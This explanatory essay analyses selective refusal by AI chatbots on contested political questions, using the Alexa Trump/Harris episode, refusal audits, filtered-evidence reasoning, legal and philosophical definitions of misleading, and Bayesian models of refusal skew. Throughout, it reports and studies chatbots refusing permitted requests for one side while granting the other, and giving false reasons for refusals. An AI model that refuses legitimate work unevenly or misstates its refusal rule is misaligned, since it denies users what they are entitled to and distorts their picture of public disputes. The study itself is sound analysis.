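# Selective refusal by AI chatbots on contested topics and the overall impressions it leaves

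## What selective refusal is

Selective refusal is a pattern in which an AI chatbot declines a request about one side of a dispute but grants the matching request about the other. Even if every answer is true and the chatbot openly acknowledges each refusal, the user may still come away with a false picture of the dispute.

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, gave a plain example of selective refusal in September 2024, two months before the US presidential election. In a video that spread on X, a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. According to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), Alexa replied, "I cannot provide content that promotes a specific political party or a specific candidate." When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments"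 and mentioned that she was the first female vice president. Reporters at Fox News Digital repeated the test, and Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* describes the same split on Echo Dot and Echo Pop speakers. The Echo Show answered both questions with muddled remarks about election dates. Amazon's staff also found a post in which Alexa gave "several reasons" when asked why someone should *not* vote for Trump. A user could therefore get reasons to vote for Harris and reasons to vote against Trump, but no reasons to vote for him.

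Amazon called the replies an error. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives a fuller explanation from one unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to House Judiciary Committee staff. According to the source, Amazon's information team wrote "manual overrides", which are fixed replies that Alexa gives to certain questions. It had written them for Trump and Joe Biden but not for Harris, because hardly anyone was asking about her. Between 21 July and 2 September, Alexa received 225 requests for reasons to vote for Harris and 14,000 for Trump. Internal documents that The Washington Post obtained point to a different part of the system, a language model called Info LLM that Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate. The two accounts are compatible if the Harris question had no override and so went to the language model, which answered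 it. Amazon added an override for Harris within two hours of the video.

On this account, nobody at Amazon decided to favour Harris, though many people assumed somebody had. A Trump spokesman accused the company of election interference. The day after the video, Graham (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Amazon's chief executive that many conservatives saw the episode as "exhibit A" of a liberal bias among such companies.

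### What counts as a refusal

A refusal here means a reply that does not do what the person asked, whether or not the chatbot says it is refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or promise to do it and then fail to. The study gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17 percent of the requests and partly with 4 percent. A safety filter blocked another 2 percent, and the models replied to the remaining 77 percent without complying. These figures don't show how often chatbots refuse political questions, but those refusals take the same forms.

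Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sort refusals into three kinds. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a speech in favour of rent control. The bluntest refusal is an error message, shown when software around the model stops the request and no reply arrives. A slightly more polite refusal is a stored sentence that is the same for everyone who asks. The third kind is a refusal the model writes itself, in wording that varies from one occasion to the next.

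Partial refusal is harder to define. Li and colleagues use the term for a reply that delivers only a recognisable part of the task, such as an opening paragraph. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, use it for a reply that does the task but adds a disclaimer or ethical reservations. A complete speech with a warning at the top would therefore count as full compliance in the first study and partial refusal in the second. The distinction is also difficult to apply. Khorramrouz and Levy used language models to sort replies and checked the results against human readers. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98 percent for outright refusals but only about 54 percent for compliance and 56 percent for partial refusal.

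A chatbot can also change the task, for example by giving a balanced history of rent control to someone who asked for a speech supporting it. Li and colleagues found that 39 percent of refusals contained some substantive alternative of this kind, usually alongside an explicit refusal. But about one refusal in ten contained no direct statement that the model would not do the task. These are the easiest to miss, both for users and for auditors who search for phrases like "I can't help with that".

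The form of selective refusal that is hardest to measure is the non-committal answer, which describes the sides of a question without taking one. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked six AI systems "So should abortion be legal?" and counted every reply in which the system gave no view of its own as a refusal. Gemma, an open model from Google, was asked the question in 300 conversations, and in each one the user pressed twice for a direct answer. Gemma took no position in any of its 900 replies, so its refusal rate is 100 percent. But its replies to the opening question were long accounts of both sides. An audit that records only explicit declines, as most of the audits Timoneda reviews do, would find few or no refusals among those 300 opening replies.

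Both counts are defensible. Someone who asks "should it be legal?" wants a verdict and does not get one, so the reply is a refusal by the definition above. But the reply still gives the arguments of both camps, which an error message does not. Refusal rates from two audits are comparable only if both treat non-committal answers the same way.

### What makes a refusal selective

Refusal is selective when a chatbot refuses one request but grants another that differs only in the side it takes, its target, its language or who is asking. The table gives an invented pair of requests for each kind of difference.

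| What the refusal depends on | One request | Its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Political side | "Write a slogan for a party that wants lower taxes." | "Write a slogan for a party that wants higher taxes." |
| Claim or counterclaim | "Make the case that minimum wages cost jobs." | "Make the case that minimum wages do not cost jobs." |
| Person or government named | "List the main criticisms of Canada's government." | "List the main criticisms of India's government." |
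| Language | "Has the prime minister broken any promises?", in English | The same question, in Hungarian |
| The asker's apparent views | "I volunteer for a gun-rights group. Should rifles be easier to buy?" | "I volunteer for a gun-control group. Should rifles be easier to buy?" |

Researchers call two such requests paired prompts, and refusing one while granting the other is a one-sided refusal. Some kinds of selective refusal are easier for ordinary users to spot than others. Anyone with an Alexa speaker could ask about Trump and then about Harris, which is how the case came to light. When the refusal depends on the asker's views, a user sees only one half of the pair, so a person who gets no answer cannot know that somebody else got one, as Timoneda points out.

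A single one-sided refusal proves little. Chatbots generate text with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed a minute later. Developers also change their systems. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that in mid-April 2023 ChatGPT would write a poem about Biden but not one about Trump, and that in early May it would write both. To establish a tilt, an auditor has to repeat the paired requests and check which side is refused more often. If a chatbot refuses the left-wing request in ten pairs and the right-wing request in ten others, its refusals are erratic but don't favour a side.

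### Slanted answers, even refusals and harmful requests

Most public argument about political bias in chatbots is about the content of their answers, which is a separate matter from selective refusal. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which The Washington Post asked the models more than two dozen political questions. The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

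The word limit drew objections. Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers, replied that Claude normally has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects first that virtually no real user imposes such a limit. The objection has some merit, because a model limited to 30 words may drop the second side to save space. But even if the figures hold up, they measure the arguments in the answers, not which requests the models refuse. A chatbot could give balanced answers and still refuse twice as many requests from one camp, or it could answer every request with a slant. Gemini looked like the most balanced model in the Post's test because it gave both-sides answers, but Timoneda's rule would count those answers as refusals whenever the user had asked for a verdict.

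Refusing a whole topic evenly is different from refusing selectively. After Amazon added the missing override, Alexa declined to promote Harris in the same words that it used for Trump, so it was refusing more requests but less selectively. *Poli-Bias* (2026) audits chatbots by comparing their replies to paired requests about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fully refused 21.1 percent of requests, but it refused exactly one of the two requests in only 3.8 percent of pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B fully refused only 10.6 percent of requests, but it refused exactly one of the two in 12.2 percent of pairs.

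If a model refuses a share *r* of all requests, and a share *o* of pairs are one-sided, then it refuses both halves in *r* − *o*/2 of the pairs. GPT-OSS-120B refused both halves in about 19 percent of pairs, and Qwen did so in 4.5 percent. Roughly 9 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's refusals had a granted counterpart, compared with 58 percent of Qwen's. Qwen was therefore the more selective model, even though GPT-OSS-120B refused more requests overall. These figures do not show which country, if any, benefited from the one-sided refusals.

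Khorramrouz and Levy use the phrase "selective refusal bias" for a safety flaw in which models refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than others. They took 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay arguing that members of some group should not hold important jobs, and filled in each with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. Among sexual orientations, they refused least often when the target was heterosexual. The differences were statistically significant in every case except GPT-4o on gender.

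A chatbot that writes abuse about the French but not about Mexicans resembles the Alexa case, in that swapping one name changes whether the system complies. But refusing to write abuse deprives nobody of a legitimate argument, so the fault is in the abuse the chatbot agrees to write, and the fix is to refuse both requests. On a contested question, where informed people disagree and both requests are reasonable, the refusal itself may be the fault.

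### Where refusals come from

A system's refusal rule is whatever determines which requests it refuses. This rule is often unwritten. Developers shape chatbots through preference training. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. If the raters tend to prefer polite refusals on some subject, the chatbot can learn to refuse requests about it even if nobody decided that it should.

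Developers also write rules down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a "constitution". According to Timoneda, the people who rate answers apply such documents together with their own judgment. After training, a company can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can also add separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model or alter an answer before it reaches the user. Alexa's overrides worked in much the same way, from outside the language model.

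The form of a refusal gives some hint of its source. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and word-for-word repeated texts come from filters, and that varied refusals come from training. But this hint can be weak, as it was with Alexa. Fox News Digital's reporters heard three different wordings of the refusal about Trump, which looks like a model composing its own replies, but the source in Fox Business attributed the refusals to pre-programmed overrides. Amazon may have stored several texts, or a model may have written some of them. Public knowledge of the cause comes from leaked documents and an account of a private briefing. Most cases offer neither, and because developers disclose only part of how they build these systems, Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced the behaviour.

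## Whether true answers and open refusals can add up to a false impression

Suppose that everything Alexa told people about Kamala Harris was true, and that it openly declined every request about Donald Trump. The claim that its users could still have come away with a false picture rests on an argument in five steps:

1. Every answer the chatbot gives is true.
2. It refuses requests on one side of a dispute more often than requests on the other.
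3. People judge the dispute by what the chatbot has given them.
4. They do not know the refusal rule, or they know it and do not correct for it.
5. So their beliefs about the dispute move, although the chatbot told them nothing false.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because beliefs can also move towards the truth. A chatbot that explains how we know the Moon landings happened, and refuses to argue that NASA staged them, will change some people's minds without misleading anybody. To show that refusals create a false impression, the argument also needs the premise that the refused material would have made the picture more accurate. Even when informed people disagree about the answer to a contested question, this premise can be checked against how much they can say for each side. For example, someone who believes that nobody has a serious argument for rent control is wrong about the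 debate, regardless of how rent control affects housing.

### How much each premise matters

The first premise, that the answers are true, serves only to isolate the effect of the refusals, since people go wrong more easily if some answers are false. "True" also has to be read loosely, because much of what people request from a chatbot is advocacy, and calling Harris "a strong candidate" is not true or false in the way that a statement about a date is. The argument requires only that the facts in each answer are right and that no single answer is misleading by itself.

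An auditor can measure unequal refusal with paired prompts, but even a huge gap in refusal rates can have little effect. So few people asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Harris that its answers can hardly have affected a national election. The video of the two replies reached far more people, and it mostly changed what they thought of Amazon. If Fox Business's source was right that the replies differed because an override was missing, viewers who blamed a decision by the company got a false impression from an accurate recording.

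How much people rely on one chatbot to judge a dispute depends on what else they know or can consult. A trade unionist who has argued about minimum wages for twenty years loses little when a chatbot refuses to discuss them, while a student new to the subject may have nothing else to go on. News readers face a similar problem. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on how rare events fill the news, argues that people who read more news may end up knowing less, because the facts they collect are usually true but give them an increasingly distorted idea of what is normal. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but it describes how selection alone can leave a false impression, without any refusals.

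### True reports and the rule behind them

The argument depends mostly on the premise about the refusal rule. Two posts on the forum LessWrong explain why. They concern filtered evidence, which LessWrong's glossary page *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a salesman with a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law allows him to make only true statements, but he does not have to tell the buyer everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because boxes with diamonds are known to be more likely than empty boxes to have one. But the buyer can't be right to raise her estimate at every true remark, because a salesman with enough remarks to choose from could then make her believe anything he likes.

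Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. How confident a listener should be that the coin favours heads depends on how the reporter chose which flips to announce. Each head doubles the odds, because it is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, and each tail halves them. If the reporter had decided in advance to announce those three flips however they landed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of about 0.89. If the reporter announces every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

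Yudkowsky concludes that the listener should update on the fact that a speaker with a particular reporting rule said the fourth flip was heads, not simply on the fact that it was heads.

Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, uses the same coin to consider a listener who is wrong about how the reporter chooses which flips to report. A perfect reasoner who knows the reporter's rule is never misled by the selection, but one who is mistaken about it can assign a probability of 0.89 when she should assign 0.06. The problem gets worse when the reporter has more flips to choose from. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a reporter whom people wrongly trust to be impartial could list only those 100 and persuade them that the coin favours tails.

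The fourth premise, as people usually put it, is therefore too loose, because not knowing the rule isn't enough to mislead a careful person. If she is unsure whether the reporter is picking out heads, her estimate should fall somewhere between 0.06 and 0.89, and she will know that it is uncertain. She is misled when she is confident in the wrong rule, usually because she believes the selection is fair. So the premise should be that people think the refusal rule is more even than it is, or know that it is uneven and fail to allow for it. On this version, people can be misled without being foolish, since it is reasonable for someone who thinks the selection is fair to judge the dispute by what she has received.

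It can also be reasonable to be moved by a one-sided case. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a reply to an earlier Yudkowsky post, dkl9 (2023) argues that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that for many false claims a hired arguer with ordinary resources won't manage it. If a chatbot produces a really good case for rent control, that is some evidence that rent control has merit, even if the same chatbot would never have produced the case against. Yudkowsky himself warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. He argues that somebody who dislikes an argument probably knows the dispute already, including the best points on her own side, so she has no reason to imagine that more points are being hidden from her. He reserves the warning about one-sided sources for people who are hearing about a matter for the first time.

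#### A refusal is visible

The coin reporter leaves out flips without saying so, whereas a user who gets the reply "I can't help with that" knows that an answer is missing. One might therefore argue that open refusals cannot mislead anyone, since the user can look elsewhere.

The objection rules out one kind of error, since nobody who reads the refusal will think she has been given the other side's case. But she still has to guess why she wasn't given it. The comments under Yudkowsky's post include a dispute about what a buyer should infer when a salesman stops talking. Yudkowsky held that the buyer's estimate should start at one half, rise with each point the salesman makes, and then drop sharply when he finishes, because this shows he has no more points. Another commenter, who signs as "g", imagined that lightning kills the salesman just as he is about to give his reasons. The buyer's estimate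 should then stay almost exactly at one half, since the lightning had nothing to do with the box.

A chatbot's refusal to defend a position is evidence against that position if the model declined because there is no decent defence of it, but not if a filter blocks any request that contains a candidate's name. The user may see identical wording in both cases. An essay in Phenomenal World uses the term "ambiguous evidence" for evidence that even a rational person will struggle to interpret. Its example is someone who flips a coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The remark could be a hint, a trick, or a trick on people who expect a trick. A refusal is ambiguous in the same way, and can lead some people to conclude that the refused side has no case and others to conclude that somebody is suppressing a good one.

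Some refusals make matters worse by creating the mistaken belief that the argument depends on. Alexa told people who asked about Trump that it could not promote any specific party or candidate. Anyone who believed this would wrongly conclude that Alexa applied the same rule to every candidate.

#### Whether telling people the rule would help

Davis suggests that people who must filter what they say should at least tell others how they filter it, because a listener who knows the rule can allow for it. His slogan is "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Readers of the post liked the slogan but raised several problems with it.

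One reader couldn't think of a plausible way to say "this is cherry-picked" without also signalling that he thought the accepted view was wrong. A company would have the same trouble if it announced that its chatbot refuses conservative requests more often than liberal ones, since few people would take this as a neutral technical note. Another reader pointed out that such a notice goes out of date, because a harmless subject may become politically contested within a year. The developer may also not know the chatbot's rule for refusing if the model picked it up in training.

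The most discouraging reply came from a reader who tried to find a way to identify a suspected filter. He proposed reading three newspapers from the same political camp. Facts that help the camp should appear in all three, and awkward facts only in some, so the gaps would reveal the filter. But he noticed that newspapers also differ because they cover different cities and have limited space, and decided he was trying to extract a signal from noise. A reader who knows that somebody is manipulating her still doesn't know how far to correct, or even in which direction.

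One biased source is easier to correct for than many that share a bias. In Davis's example, if a single reporter favours heads, her reports will stand out from everybody else's. But if the same social pressure acts on every reporter, honest reporters will all leave out the same things, and there will be no different reports to compare theirs with. So putting a refused question to a second chatbot helps only if its refusals don't favour the same side as the first one's. Another reader was more hopeful and argued that political camps constantly spread each other's facts, because people quote their opponents to mock them. That probably happens on social media, but it is less helpful to somebody alone with a chatbot.

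### Lies, half-truths and pure omissions

Critics of selective refusal often call it deception. Its defenders say that the system told no lies, and they are right about that. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers now dispute whether the intent is necessary, but both sides still require the person to *say* something.

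Chisholm and Feehan (1977) define stating in *The intent to deceive*. In their definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a speaker states something to a hearer if she believes that her words have a standard use in some language that expresses it, and utters them intending the hearer to believe that she meant them in that use. Chisholm and Feehan also distinguish stating from asserting. Their examples, as Mahon explains in a chapter on the subject, are of people who wink, cross their fingers or speak ironically while declaring something. Such a speaker makes a statement without assuring the hearer that it can be trusted, an assurance that some philosophers build into assertion.

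By this test, "I can't help with that" is a statement about what the chatbot will do. It makes no claim about rent control or Donald Trump, so it cannot be a lie about them, and neither can a thousand such replies together. A refusal can still include a false statement about the refusal itself, such as an untrue reason for it.

Misleading covers more than lying. Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012) examines the difference between what a speaker says and what she gets across. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book quotes the stock example, Bill Clinton's remark about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the relationship had ended by then, the present-tense sentence was strictly true, but it could easily leave listeners thinking there had never been one. Many people feel that misleading is less bad than lying. Saul argues in *Just go ahead and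 lie* that, other things being equal, it is not, outside a few special settings. Times Higher Education's review of the 2012 book reports her explanation of the feeling: the person who is misled seems to take part in her own deception, and so to share the blame. Defending open refusals on the grounds that the user could have looked elsewhere appeals to the same feeling. If Saul is right, a user's drawing the false conclusion herself does not excuse whoever led her to it. But Saul is writing about people who mislead on purpose, which may not be what happens with a chatbot.

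#### Where the law draws the line

American securities law has a sharper distinction. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), Macquarie had a subsidiary that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Macquarie did not discuss an upcoming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel in its public offering documents. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41 percent. Moab Partners sued under a rule that forbids making false statements or leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading.

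The Court ruled unanimously that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. In the Court's example, a seller tells a buyer that there may be two new roads near the property but doesn't mention a third that might run straight through it. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. If a child eats a whole cake, not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he "had dessert" is a half-truth. A court applying the rule therefore has to identify a statement first and then decide whether it needed qualification.

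Moab replied that reasonable investors know companies must by law report trends likely to affect their income, so when a company reports none, investors will assume there are none. The Court rejected this argument because accepting it would have left the words "statements made" in the rule with no effect. The decision settles what investors can sue for under one rule, but it does not show that nobody formed a false belief in the way Moab described. The Court expressly declined to say when a statement counts as a misleading half-truth.

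Moab's argument fits chatbots better than it fit the rule. Someone who doesn't know what a system can do learns almost nothing when it refuses to write a slogan, so the refusal is close to a pure omission. But a user who has seen the same system write slogans for everything from dog food to tax reform expects an answer, so the refusal means something to her, even if she misreads it.

A run of true answers on one side and refusals on the other looks more like the case of the seller and his roads. But the pattern is difficult to call a half-truth, because it can seem to mislead no one. A user who receives both the answer and the matching refusal can see the tilt, and a user who receives only one of them sees no pattern that could mislead her.

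Selective refusals do mislead people, because real requests seldom come in matched pairs. Someone may ask for a slogan in March, a speech in April and a list of objections in June, and blame each refusal on the wording of that request. Small differences are also hard to notice. If a chatbot refuses a fifth of all political requests at random, a user who makes ten requests on each side has about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least two more refusals on one side than on the other. A chatbot that refuses 30 percent of requests on one side and 10 percent on the other would, on average, show her a gap of two. Twenty requests are too few for her to tell the two systems apart. A moderate tilt could therefore go unnoticed for years, unlike Alexa's total split, which was easy to catch on video.

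#### Deception needs intent

Most definitions of deception require an intent to deceive, and by the account given to Fox Business, nobody at Amazon had one. The objection that no deception took place is therefore correct, but the argument still stands, because a person can be misled without anyone having deceived her. Whether she is misled depends on what she believes and how she came to believe it, not on what anyone was trying to do. None of the five steps involves anyone's aims, so they support only the claim that she is misled.

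Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak Against It*, give a reason to take even the milder charge seriously. People want not to have false beliefs, both for its own sake and to avoid the trouble such beliefs cause. If there is a duty to further other people's welfare, and getting what one wants is part of welfare, then there is often something directly wrong with causing a false belief. This reasoning starts from the person who holds the belief, so it applies to careless developers as well as cunning ones, though the careless ones are presumably less to blame.

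An accidental tilt can also become intentional, as when a company learns from an audit that its chatbot refuses one side more often and leaves it that way because the result is convenient. It is less clear whether the company is then deceiving its users, since it has only let the tilt continue. Fehige and Wessels list the difference between committing and omitting among the matters that make deception hard to define.

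### A librarian and her readers

These distinctions are easier to see with a person in the chatbot's place. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. Its library has ten books in favour and ten against, all accurate and equally good. Readers cannot see the shelves and have to ask the librarian to fetch the books.

In the first version, the librarian fetches only books in favour and tells everybody so. She does her job badly, but she doesn't mislead a reader who listens to her, because that reader knows she has heard only one side and which side it was. The reader doesn't know what the other ten books say, or even that there are ten. The listener in the coin example could work out the missing flips because she knew there had been ten flips and that an unreported flip could only be tails, but a reader can't work out the contents of a book she hasn't read. A sensible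 reader will therefore hold back her verdict or go to another library. If she forgets the warning by the time she votes, the false impression comes from her failure to correct for the missing books, since the librarian gave her what she needed to avoid it.

In the second version, the librarian behaves the same way but doesn't announce her rule. She still refuses openly, and when a reader asks for a book against closing the street, she says, "I'm afraid I can't get you that one." A reader who asks for one book on each side and goes home with only one might think the other is out on loan, which does no harm. But if she supposes the library didn't think it worth keeping, she has formed a false belief about the dispute from a true book and an honest refusal. If the librarian hoped she would think so, the librarian deceived her. If the librarian was working through a list her predecessor left,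 and had never noticed it was lopsided, the reader was misled although nobody deceived her.

Selective refusal doesn't affect a reader who only ever wanted books in favour, because she gets everything she asks for. Her picture may be very one-sided, but an even-handed librarian would have given her the same books.

#### A thousand readers who never compare

In the third version, a thousand undecided readers each ask for one book, 500 for a book in favour of closing the street and 500 for a book against. The librarian fetches every book in favour but refuses 300 of the requests for books against. Nobody talks about it afterwards. One might object that this misleads no one, because each reader has seen only one reply and the pattern exists only in the librarian's records.

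The objection holds for each reader individually. Those who got a book have learned something true, and the other 300 have learned little or nothing. But suppose each reader who got a book adopts its view. The town now has 500 people in favour, 200 against and 300 undecided, so 71 percent of those with an opinion want the street closed. A librarian who refused 150 requests on each side would have turned away just as many people and left the town split 350 to 350. The uneven refusals have changed public opinion without giving anyone a bad reason for her view. Real readers are harder to persuade, and many ask for books that already agree with them, so the true effect would be smaller, but it would still favour closing the street.

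The false impression soon reaches individuals too. When the town holds a meeting, everyone hears five informed people in favour for every two against. People can reasonably treat the opinions of those who have read up on a subject as a guide to the evidence, and anyone who does so will conclude that the evidence favours closing the street. They then hold a false belief about the dispute, even if they have seen only the results of the pattern and have never visited the library.

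It also matters whether the librarian refuses the same books every time. Suppose each of the ten books against gets 50 requests. If she refuses 60 percent of these requests at random, every book still reaches about 20 readers. If she always refuses the same six books, she still turns down 300 requests in total, but the arguments in those six reach nobody.

A toy model in Davis's post suggests how much this could matter. It has nine relevant facts, of which three suit the Greens, three suit the Blues and three suit neither. Davis scores a public debate by its entropy, a measure of how evenly attention is spread over the facts. With equal attention to all nine, the score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17. If the Greens run the town and suppress every Blue fact, six facts are left and the score falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.58. But if each honest person can get away with mentioning one Blue fact, and different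 people pick different ones, all three Blue facts circulate at a third of the normal frequency and the score is about 3.03. Davis tells his readers to be sceptical of these made-up assumptions, and one reader doubted that the score captures what a town loses when the three hidden facts all favour the same side. Still, the comparison seems sound, because a public can recover an argument only if at least a few people have heard it.

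By this reasoning, a filter that always blocks the same argument does more damage to public debate than a chatbot that refuses just as often but erratically. The filter is also much easier to detect, because any two readers who asked for one of the six banned books would get the same refusal and could discover the pattern by talking to each other.

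## How selective silence changes belief

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions and gets seven answers and three refusals has to decide what the refusals are worth as evidence. The standard method for this is Bayes' rule, which lay behind the doubling and halving of odds in Yudkowsky's coin example. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. With odds, the rule is:

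new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the coin example, it was 2 for each head and 1/2 for each tail. Evidence that is equally likely under either hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

Suppose ten independent published studies have examined whether closing a high street to cars helps its shops. Five found that it does and five that it doesn't. Each one doubles the odds in favour of its own finding, so reading all ten would leave a person's odds unchanged. A reader who starts at even odds asks a chatbot what each study found. It describes all five favourable studies and two of the unfavourable ones, and refuses to discuss the other three.

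If she ignores the refusals, she doubles the odds five times and halves them twice, reaching 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If she knows that each refusal hides one ordinary unfavourable study, she halves the odds three more times and is back at 50 percent. If she suspects that the chatbot is hiding the most damaging studies, and so counts each of the three as two ordinary ones, she divides the 8 to 1 odds by 4 three times and reaches 1 to 8, or 11 percent.

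The same ten replies can therefore leave one reader fairly sure that the closure helps and another fairly sure that it doesn't. If a reader counts each refusal as evidence against the closure by a factor of *f*, her final odds that it helps are 8 to *f*³, which match the full evidence only when *f* is 2. A company that tilted its chatbot's refusals to promote one side could harm that side if its users were suspicious enough.

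Multiplying like this is only right when the evidence is independent. If all five favourable studies covered the same row of shops, the last four would add little, and odds of 8 to 1 would be too high even for someone who had seen every study.

### Measuring the skew

One can also compare the answers with the full set of evidence before interpreting the refusals. Each item has a score *Y*, which is +1 if it supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it, and a probability *a* that the chatbot answers a request for it. The true average score is E[*Y*], where E is the average over all items. In the long run, an item with a 90 percent chance of an answer appears 0.9 times per request, so the average score of the items people receive is E[*aY*] / E[*a*].

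The covariance of *Y* and *a*, written Cov(*Y*, *a*), is E[*aY*] − E[*a*]E[*Y*]. It is positive when items in favour are more likely to get an answer. Subtracting the true average from the average of what people receive gives the skew:

E[*aY*] / E[*a*] − E[*Y*] = Cov(*Y*, *a*) / E[*a*]

Suppose two sides are equally large and a chatbot answers 90 percent of requests on the +1 side and 60 percent on the −1 side. The true average is 0 and the average answer rate is 0.75. E[*aY*] is half of 0.9 minus half of 0.6, or 0.15, and the covariance is also 0.15 because the true average is 0. The skew is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, so 60 percent of the answers favour the claim and 40 percent oppose it, although the evidence is evenly split.

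With two equal sides, the skew is the difference between the two answer rates divided by their sum, so comparing refusal rates can be a poor guide to it. The chatbot in the example refuses 40 percent of requests on one side and 10 percent on the other, a fourfold gap. A chatbot that refuses 4 percent and 1 percent has the same fourfold gap, but its skew is only about 0.015. Most people would call refusal rates of 97.5 percent and 90 percent nearly equal treatment, yet a chatbot with those rates answers one side four times as often as the other, which gives a skew of 0.6.

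Equal refusal rates don't guarantee a skew of zero either, because arguments differ in strength. Suppose each side has four weak arguments that each double the odds in its favour and one strong argument that multiplies them by 16, or four doublings. The chatbot refuses one request on each side, withholding a weak argument in favour and the strong argument against. An auditor would record a refusal rate of 20 percent on both sides. A reader who ignores the refusals gets seven doublings in favour and four against, so she ends up at 8 to 1, as she did when the chatbot withheld three of the ten studies. The formula accounts for this if *Y* measures the strength of an argument as well as its direction.

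### Why a well-informed reader is not skewed on average

As with the coin reporter, a skewed set of answers doesn't have to skew the beliefs of someone who knows the rule used to select them. Suppose closing a street helps the shops in half of all towns, and a single study gets the right result two times in three. A favourable result then doubles the odds that the closure helps, and an unfavourable one halves them. The chatbot reports a favourable result 90 percent of the time and an unfavourable one 60 percent of the time.

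If the closure helps, the chance of a refusal is 2/3 × 10 percent plus 1/3 × 40 percent, or 20 percent. If it doesn't help, the chance is 1/3 × 10 percent plus 2/3 × 40 percent, or 30 percent. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the closure helps by 2/3, and a reader who began at 50 percent should drop to 40 percent. The table compares her with a reader who ignores refusals and one who assumes that every refusal hides an unfavourable result.

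| Reply | How often it comes | Belief of a reader who knows the rates | Belief if she ignores refusals | Belief if she assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 45% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Unfavourable result | 30% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Refusal | 25% | 40% | 50% | 33% |
| Average over all replies | | 50% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

The reader who knows the rates ends up, on average, with the same belief she started with, whatever the rates are. In *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper about how people interpret favourable and unfavourable reports, Milgrom (1981) relies on what he calls a well-known identity of probability theory, that the average of a person's beliefs after the evidence equals her belief before it. If some replies would raise her belief, others must lower it by enough to balance them. When a chatbot refuses unfavourable results more often, each refusal counts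 against the claim, and the refusals exactly offset the surplus of favourable answers.

She still loses information. If she had to guess whether the closure helps, she would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if the chatbot never refused. She can also be far off in a particular dispute. With the ten studies, she would divide the 8 to 1 odds by 1.5 for each refusal and arrive at about 70 percent, although the full evidence supports 50 percent. She has reasoned correctly from what she knows, and over many disputes her errors in opposite directions cancel out.

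The result depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is that she knows how often the chatbot refuses and how that rate varies with the answer it would have given. Her starting belief must also match how often such claims are true. If it doesn't, her beliefs still average out according to her own probabilities, but not in reality. Finally, she has to remember the refusals, because if she recalls only the answers a month later, she is in the same position as the reader who ignores refusals.

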